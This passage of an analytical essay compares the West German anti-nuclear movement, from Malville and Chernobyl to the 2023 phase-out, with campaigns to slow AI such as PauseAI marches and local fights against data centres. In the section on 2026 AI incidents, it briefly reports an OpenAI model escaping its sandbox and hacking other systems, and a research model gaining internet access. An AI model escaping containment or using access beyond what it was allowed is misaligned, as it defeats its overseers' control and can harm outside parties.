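His evidence for disruption is a comparison with France. In July 1977 between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the breeder reactor at Malville, and the march ended in violence. The French government changed nothing, and the main parties argued about who should own the nuclear industry. In West Germany, by contrast, state branches of the Social Democrats and Free Democrats turned against nuclear power after the clashes at Brokdorf. In December 1977 their government in Bonn revised its energy programme, changing its aim from as much nuclear power as possible to as much as necessary.

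The sequence fits, but the statistics cannot show that protest caused the cancellations, because Kolb counts reactors a country did not build, whatever the reason. He also gives his top score for party conflict to countries where a major party opposed new reactors, which is close to the outcome he wants to explain. *The Policy Impact of Social Movements* (Giugni and Yamasaki, 2009) reached a similar conclusion by another method. It studied the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995 and found that protest mattered mainly in combination with allies in parliament or favourable public opinion. The data include four periods of heavy anti-nuclear protest, and nuclear policy changed after only one of them, in Italy in 1986.

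### Spring 1986

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and fallout reached West Germany within days. People couldn't see or taste it, so they depended on officials, but the officials disagreed. The federal government said that there was no acute danger and that German reactors were not comparable with Soviet ones. Its radiation advisers accepted up to 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of milk, while Hesse, where the Green politician Joschka Fischer was environment minister, accepted only 20. State and local authorities banned fresh vegetables, closed playgrounds and swimming pools, and called off sports events. In Kehl, on the Rhine, children had to keep off the grass, while the French authorities across the bridge in Strasbourg said that lettuces very similar to those in Kehl were harmless.

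Public opinion turned sharply against nuclear power. Koopmans and Duyvendak report that West Germans who found its risks unacceptable outnumbered those who found it worthwhile by 11 percentage points in 1978 and by 19 points in 1987. But Kolb's average from the same series of European surveys, for 1978, 1982 and 1984, has supporters ahead by 4 points. If both studies counted the answers in the same way, supporters must have led by an average of about 12 points in 1982 and 1984, and opinion then moved against nuclear power by some 30 points within three years, with Chernobyl the obvious cause.

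Chancellor Helmut Kohl responded on 6 June by creating a federal ministry for the environment, nature conservation and reactor safety. It took over reactor safety, radiation protection and most environmental law from the interior ministry, and nature conservation from the agriculture ministry. The new minister could also give the states binding instructions, because they license reactors on the federal government's behalf. Kohl appointed Walter Wallmann, the Christian Democratic mayor of Frankfurt. Kohl had an urgent political motive for creating the ministry, because the interior minister had been heavily criticised for his handling of the accident and Lower Saxony was due to vote nine days later. Albrecht's Christian Democrats and their allies kept power there by a single seat. The ministry lasted, but it did not bring reactor closures nearer, and Brokdorf started up four months later.

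The opposition changed its policy much more than the government did. The Social Democrats had already come out against the reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria in 1984. After Chernobyl, their government in North Rhine-Westphalia refused to license the finished breeder reactor at Kalkar, and later in 1986 the party's federal congress resolved to phase out nuclear power within ten years. In the federal election of January 1987, the Greens rose from 5.6 to 8.3 percent of the vote, but Kohl's coalition still won. A few weeks later, the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens in Hesse broke up over a plutonium fuel factory at Hanau.

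### Why the surge came only in West Germany

Koopmans and Duyvendak used Chernobyl to test whether a shock by itself produces protest. They counted the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper per country in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland from 1975 to 1989, using the highest attendance figure in each report. After Chernobyl the number of protests rose sharply in West Germany, where people held mass demonstrations, blocked roads and sabotaged electricity pylons. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations but only slightly more protests than before. In France protests became a little more frequent but not noticeably larger, and the Dutch count did not change. Germans demonstrated in Saarbrücken against the French plant at Cattenom, which went unchallenged in France.

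They explain the difference by what was already happening in each country. In West Germany the campaign against the Wackersdorf plant had been growing since 1985, and 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month before Chernobyl. The movement therefore already had working groups, public attention and a building site to march to. It also had reason to hope. The Social Democrats sided with it over Wackersdorf, several state branches of the Free Democrats opposed the plant, and even the federal president, the Christian Democrat Richard von Weizsäcker, voiced doubts about nuclear power. But the federal and Bavarian governments refused to give way, so protest still seemed necessary.

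Elsewhere these conditions were missing, or governments removed them. The Dutch government was about to choose sites for two new plants, but an election was close and it quickly postponed the decision. Only a few dozen people came to the rallies. The Swiss government put off its most disputed project, Kaiseraugst, in October. In France all the major parties stood by nuclear power, and there was no state government to contradict Paris when it played down the fallout.

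The four countries received different doses of radiation, which weakens the test. Over the first year, doses were middling in West Germany and Switzerland and small in France and the Netherlands. Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could have known this in the first weeks, and that large crowds came to Brokdorf, in a region with little fallout. The Swiss case supports their argument, since Switzerland had a middling dose but much less protest than West Germany. Chernobyl probably did add to the surge in German protest, as they acknowledge, but the campaign was already large before the accident.

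From 1975 to 1989, protests drew 26,000 participants per million inhabitants in West Germany and 24,000 in Switzerland, compared with 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France. The two authors conclude that partial success keeps a movement going. French opponents lost hope after the Socialists took office in 1981 and kept building nuclear plants. Dutch opponents stopped new plants early and then had to campaign against the two already running, which were much harder to stop.

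### Does public opinion follow success?

Koopmans and Duyvendak also argue that blocking plants turned the public against nuclear power, rather than the other way round. In 1978 the French were slightly against nuclear power, the Danes slightly in favour and the Italians strongly in favour. If opinion drove policy, the French movement should have done best, but France built its programme in full, and by 1987 supporters slightly outnumbered opponents there. Denmark built nothing and Italy closed its plants, and opinion in both countries moved more than 50 points against nuclear power. Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that people come to accept what they cannot change, and take a stalled programme as proof that something was wrong with it.

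France fits this well, and so does Belgium, which built more than planned while opposition shrank. Italy doesn't fit, because by Kolb's count it had lost only a quarter of its programme before Chernobyl, and it closed its reactors after a referendum in November 1987, when opinion had already turned. In Ireland, surveys found a majority for nuclear power in 1978 and against it in 1982. The government shelved its only project between the two surveys, so it is unknown whether opinion or policy changed first. Kolb believes opinion did, which requires assuming that it moved in a straight line between the surveys.

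West Germany is the hardest case for the theory. The movement's greatest success was the five years without a construction licence, yet the public apparently favoured nuclear power more in 1982 and 1984 than in 1978. It turned hostile after Chernobyl. Failure to stop a programme may well lead people to accept it, as in France, but the German figures give little reason to think that stopping plants turns people against nuclear power.

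### From Gorleben to Wackersdorf to La Hague

After Albrecht refused the reprocessing plant in 1979, the industry looked for another state, and the Bavarian premier, Franz Josef Strauß, wanted the plant. In February 1985 the company chose Wackersdorf, in a declining brown-coal district that needed jobs. The new plant would handle 350 tonnes of spent fuel a year, a quarter of the amount planned for Gorleben.

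Strauß had counted on a quiet, conservative region. But Hans Schuierer, the Social Democrat who headed the district administration, refused to approve the plans, and the Bavarian parliament changed the law so that the state could approve them instead. That winter protesters built hut villages in the forest, and the police cleared them. At Whitsun 1986, three weeks after Chernobyl, police dropped tear gas from helicopters on the crowd at the fence. In 1988 about 880,000 people signed objections, nearly half of them from Austria.

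In the spring of 1989 the energy company VEBA, one of the main backers of the Wackersdorf reprocessing plant, arranged to have German fuel reprocessed at La Hague in Normandy instead. Work at Wackersdorf stopped within weeks. Protest had contributed to the delays and cost at Wackersdorf, but VEBA chose La Hague because it was cheaper, while the Bavarian and federal governments still supported the project.

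Opponents kept reprocessing out of two German regions, but it continued elsewhere, a result called displacement. The plant at La Hague in France went on separating plutonium from German fuel, which German utilities could send there until 2005. The leftover waste came back by rail to the store at Gorleben, where protesters blocked the trains.

The builders of the breeder reactor at Kalkar finished it at a cost of about seven billion marks, but North Rhine-Westphalia would not let them load the fuel. In 1988 the federal environment minister gave the state binding instructions on how to handle the licence, and in 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld his right to do so. The federal government still abandoned the project in 1991, because nobody wanted to keep paying for an idle reactor. The state government, run by the opposition, had outlasted Bonn, which the people who protested at the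 site in 1977 could not have done alone.

### The phase-out

In a chapter on Bonn and the protests in Lakeberg and Pust, the historian Philipp Gassert judges that neither Wyhl nor Chernobyl changed the direction of federal policy. For Chernobyl, this is hard to dispute. Kohl stayed in office until 1998, his government kept the existing reactors running, and the three under construction went into service. Gassert's judgment is less convincing for the 1970s, when the government cut back its nuclear plans and tied new licences to progress on waste. But it never gave up nuclear power, and it let construction resume.

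The Social Democrats and Greens won the 1998 federal election and agreed with the utilities in 2000 to phase out nuclear power. The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extended the reactors' lives in 2010. They reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and a large majority of the Bundestag voted for a faster exit. *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a Colorado College study of the reversal, argues that the earlier phase-out and support for renewable energy helped make the reversal possible, and that France and Britain lacked comparable movements and Green parties. Kolb likewise attributes the decision to leave nuclear power partly to the Greens' place in government.

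Gassert's judgement is compatible with this view. The movement did not convert the governments it fought, but it helped create one party that wanted to close the reactors and helped divide another. Chernobyl then led the divided party to adopt the same aim. The two parties had to win a federal election before they could act. Kolb rates the Italian movement at 3 points out of 8, less than half the German score, but Italians had a quicker way to act because their voters could force a referendum, which West Germans could not do.

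## What does the case imply for movements that want to slow AI?

When campaigners against AI cite the German case, they mostly point to the closure of the last reactors in 2023. To counter the claim that useful technologies always spread in the end, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has joined AI protests, listed the German case, nuclear weapons and genetically modified crops among several precedents for holding back a powerful technology. According to the study, protest raised the chance of the German phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the chance of Europe's halt to new modified crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50.

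These figures are educated guesses. Harrison reported spending only a few hours on each case. The first version also calculated the effect of protest as though the protests had made each outcome certain, until a reader pointed out the mistake. The German estimate is for the nuclear exit between 2011 and 2023. We can learn little from it about what the occupation at Wyhl achieved, because it includes the protests after Fukushima and the Greens' threat to Angela Merkel in state elections.

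Another reader objected to comparing AI with these technologies, arguing that none of them had defenders who could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and none looked as important to a country's competitive position. The reader thought AI was closer to the railways, and that campaigners could easily learn the wrong lessons from crops and reactors. Harrison replied that the longer reactor lives granted in 2010 were worth about 73 billion euros in extra profit to German utilities, and that the utilities still lost.

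That answers the point about money better than the point about strategy. West German governments wanted reactors for prosperity and a secure energy supply, but they did not fear that a rival would gain a lasting military lead by building more of them. American politicians do fear that China could gain such a lead through AI.

### Waiting for an AI Chernobyl

Others draw lessons more from the Chernobyl accident than from the movement. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes Russell, a computer scientist, who said in early 2026 that the head of an AI company, whom he did not name, had privately called a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" the best case because it would get governments to regulate. Russell urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk before any such disaster.

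The executive was hoping for a trigger event, a widely publicised event that sets off mass protest or a policy change. Writers on AI often call this a "warning shot". Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, expects less of such events. An article by one of its staff, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), argues that they mostly amplify existing movements, and gives Chernobyl as an example.

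The protest counts by Koopmans and Duyvendak support this, because protest surged after Chernobyl only where a large campaign was already under way. Italy fits less well, since its movement was weak and it still closed its reactors after a referendum. Even after Chernobyl, the West German government regulated more but did not close any reactors in response.

Several alarming AI incidents occurred in 2026, though none was on the scale of Chernobyl. In one, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) used this incident to test how Americans respond to warnings about AI. In September the heads of leading AI companies published their own warnings, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development.

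The consequences so far have been limited:

- OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and has since resumed training.
- The US government issued an export-control directive shortly after Anthropic released two models in June, and Anthropic suspended access, according to Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*. The directive followed a product release, with no accident to prompt it.
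- The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, as CBS News reported in October.

None of this legally limits how capable a model may become. The effect on protest is also hard to judge. The crowds grew during 2026, but they were very small to begin with.

### Marches and data centres

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants to halt development of the most capable models. Its leaders da Rui and Fournes argue that people worried about catastrophe have neglected building a social movement. In February 2026 PauseAI marched past the London offices of several AI companies with Pull the Plug, a new group co-founded by Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded Extinction Rebellion. The march peaked at about 300 people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, compared with a few dozen at a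 PauseAI protest the summer before.

The numbers have risen since. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports around 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds at a march through London on 5 December. By comparison, about 100,000 people gathered in Hanover during the Gorleben campaign.

The December march had broader aims than PauseAI's. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, and called for democratic oversight. The think tank IPPR sees a wider anti-AI coalition forming in Britain that also includes children's safety campaigners. West Germany's Greens began with an equally mixed membership and lost their conservative wing within about a year.

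People disagree about whether to build such a coalition at all. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Anton Leicht, who expects a mass movement to adopt simplistic demands and obstruct workable policy. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks experts underestimate the public. Activists also disagree about breaking the law. PauseAI forbids its members any illegal activity, which rules out the main tactic at Wyhl. Some other activists have gone on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices.

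Far more people oppose the data centres that AI runs on. *The data center fight is going global* (Rogers, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48 percent of them strongly. Only 53 percent objected to living near a nuclear power plant. By July, more than 500 organisations from 47 states had joined a national coalition against data centres. Seattle had adopted a moratorium after residents sent the council 96,000 emails, and the New York State Assembly had passed what could become the first statewide moratorium.

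*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives larger totals. By its count, local opposition stalled more than 156 billion dollars of planned construction in 2025, then blocked or delayed another 130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These sums mix cancelled projects with postponed ones, which may still be built. The Brokdorf reactor, for example, ran for thirty-five years after courts and protesters had stalled it for four.

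Data centres also became an issue in the US elections of November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills, job losses and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups favouring safety rules did well. If politicians conclude that supporting the industry loses them votes, the parties may start to divide over AI. In Kolb's comparison, party conflict was more closely associated with lost reactors than the strength of the protest movement was.

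### Which arguments move people

Social Change Lab wanted to learn why so many people who worry about AI do nothing about it. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, calls this the "mobilization gap". The randomised trial that followed tested eleven arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 British adults and measured how willing they were to act after reading them. Arguments about environmental damage made people most willing to act, and arguments about human extinction least. Job losses, the harm people mention most often without prompting, also ranked well below the environment. Anger was the emotion most closely linked to willingness to act, ahead of fear or anxiety.

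The entrepreneur's essay gives some of the scores on an index that sets the environment at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the researchers recorded some behaviour as well as intentions. But signing a petition is much easier than spending a Saturday at a protest or guarding a forest site through the winter.

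Existential risk also came last in a separate test of 1,063 respondents by Emslie (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations. But jobs and children came first in this test, so the top of the ranking depends on what researchers ask and whom they ask. The low ranking of existential risk looks more reliable, though both tests came before the company heads' warnings of September 2026, which may have made the danger seem less remote.

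The campaign near Breisach followed the same pattern. It began with worries about fog over the vineyards and only later took up broader arguments about nuclear power and democracy.

Engagious recommends a similar order for American audiences: jobs, data centres and harm to children first, then the OpenAI incident, then catastrophe, and finally proposals such as government testing and a "kill switch". Nobody has yet shown that people who join over water or electricity bills will go on to support limits on the most capable models. The entrepreneur also claims that rules won by campaigning on narrow harms will help to control larger ones, but concedes that this is the least proven claim in the essay.

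The extinction argument may also work better on politicians than on the public. The same essay says ControlAI, a campaign group, used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support safety measures publicly. The German movement similarly divided its work between the crowds at Brokdorf, who put pressure on the Social Democrats, and experts from the Öko-Institut, who argued the technical case inside a parliamentary commission.

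### Wyhl and Zeewolde

The closest AI counterpart to Wyhl is probably Zeewolde, a Dutch town where Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data centre in February 2021. The project was defeated, and Rogers counts this among the clearest victories for opponents of data centres.

| | Wyhl | Zeewolde |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Riverside woodland | Farmland on a polder |
| Permit | The state government, part-owner of the utility, licensed construction | The town council approved the zoning plan in December 2021, by 11 votes to 8 |
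| Land | The village sold it after a local vote | The national government owned part of it |
| Opponents | Winegrowers, farmers, scientists and students, on both sides of the Rhine | Residents, environmental groups and members of the national parliament |
| Main means | Occupation and lawsuits | A local election and pressure on the national government |
| Outcome | Never built; the state stopped pressing for it in 1983 | Meta paused in March 2022 and withdrew that July |

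At both Wyhl and Zeewolde, the authority closest to the project approved it, and opponents won by finding another point where it could be blocked. At Wyhl, they blocked construction first at the site and then through the Freiburg court. At Zeewolde, the government owned part of the land, and Meta could not build on that part unless the government sold it. The Dutch Senate asked ministers to hold back, and in March 2022 a local party that opposed the data centre came first in the council election. Meta announced its pause within two weeks of the vote.

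The Dutch opponents won at Zeewolde in seventeen months without an occupation, while Wyhl took ten years, partly because Meta was less tied to its site. A utility has to generate power within reach of its customers and had few sites to choose from along the Rhine, but a company can do much of its computing in another country and send the results by cable. That flexibility probably also made the Dutch victory less useful. In the same month as the pause, Meta announced plans for a large data centre at Talavera de la Reina in Spain. It is unclear whether the Spanish project replaced the Dutch one, but Meta's total computing capacity kept growing. The opponents protected their farmland and the local electricity supply, which was what most of them wanted, but someone hoping to slow AI gained little beyond some delay.

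This is displacement, as when German utilities sent their spent fuel to La Hague after the defeat of the Wackersdorf reprocessing plant. Computing is easier to displace because it requires no rail shipments that protesters could blockade.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor stands in one place and produces no power until it is finished, so protesters could stop one by blocking its construction. Blocking a new data centre does not affect AI models that already exist, because companies can copy a trained model's files to any other suitable data centre. It also does not stop engineers from finding better training methods for the computers they already have.

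The main reply, in Rose's *A Strategic Opportunity On AI* (2026), is that computing on this scale still needs buildings. Rose, a campaign strategist, distrusts the voluntary slowdown that Amodei proposed and wants governments to enforce one by halting data-centre construction while they write rules. Rogers likewise points out that every data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and that elected officials have to approve or reject the project. West Germans found similar openings in their licensing system. A national moratorium would be harder to escape than a refusal in one town, though companies could still build abroad.

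Another difference is that the utility lost little by giving up Wyhl, because it could get power elsewhere and demand grew slowly. An AI company has no obvious replacement for its best model, and demand for computing has been rising. If that demand fell short of forecasts, as electricity demand did, delays won by local groups could turn into cancellations.

Each plant the West Germans stopped meant one fewer source of danger nearby, even though France kept building reactors throughout, including at Cattenom, just across the border. The same reasoning works for a town that opposes a data center because of noise or high electricity bills. It fails for someone who fears a catastrophe that would reach every country, because a model trained abroad would be as dangerous as one trained at home. National restraint could still help if it slowed the leaders, since only a handful of companies are building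 the most capable models. With so few companies, governments can also regulate them directly instead of restricting where they build. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to its models after a single directive.

The difference in timescale is the hardest to answer. Forty-eight years passed between the occupation at Wyhl and the last reactor closure, while AI companies release markedly better models within months. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, but according to Transformer, that campaign took two decades to end the trade and three more to end slavery. The German movement got some results long before the final phase-out. The government postponed the Breisach plant within weeks of the tractor procession, and the five-year gap in construction licences began less than two and a half years after the first occupation at Wyhl.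 These early delays are the part of the German record that matters to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, because a phase-out that took as long as Germany's would come too late for them.

### Winning and being wrong

Many people who study the German movement's success think its cause was mistaken. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, called the exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake. Critics like Merz argue that Germany closed working, nearly carbon-free plants while still burning coal, which warms the climate and pollutes the air. Defenders of the phase-out, among them Social Democrats in Merz's own coalition, point out that new reactors are very expensive and that the country still has no repository for nuclear waste. They add that wind and solar power have more than replaced the reactors' output.

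Both sides can be right about the output. The main question is what the new wind and solar plants would have replaced if the reactors had stayed open. If they would have replaced coal, the early closures caused deaths and added to emissions, and this harm has to be weighed against the risk of an accident that never happened in Germany. The argument is strongest against closing working reactors. It applies less to Wyhl, where the forecasts behind the project turned out to be wrong.

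A supporter of nuclear power who read Harrison's study suggested judging a movement's strategies separately from its goals, so that campaigners can learn from people they think were wrong. This is partly reasonable, because whether leasing plots of land to hundreds of citizens' initiatives slows a project down does not depend on whether the project is a good one.

The separation is less clear in the choice of arguments, because the argument that brings people in also shapes what they ask for. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, warned in Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by people who misunderstand the problem, and cited data centres' water use as an example of where the two sides disagree. A company could meet a complaint about water by changing its cooling system and still train the same model. The Breisach growers'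 complaint about fog had the same weakness.
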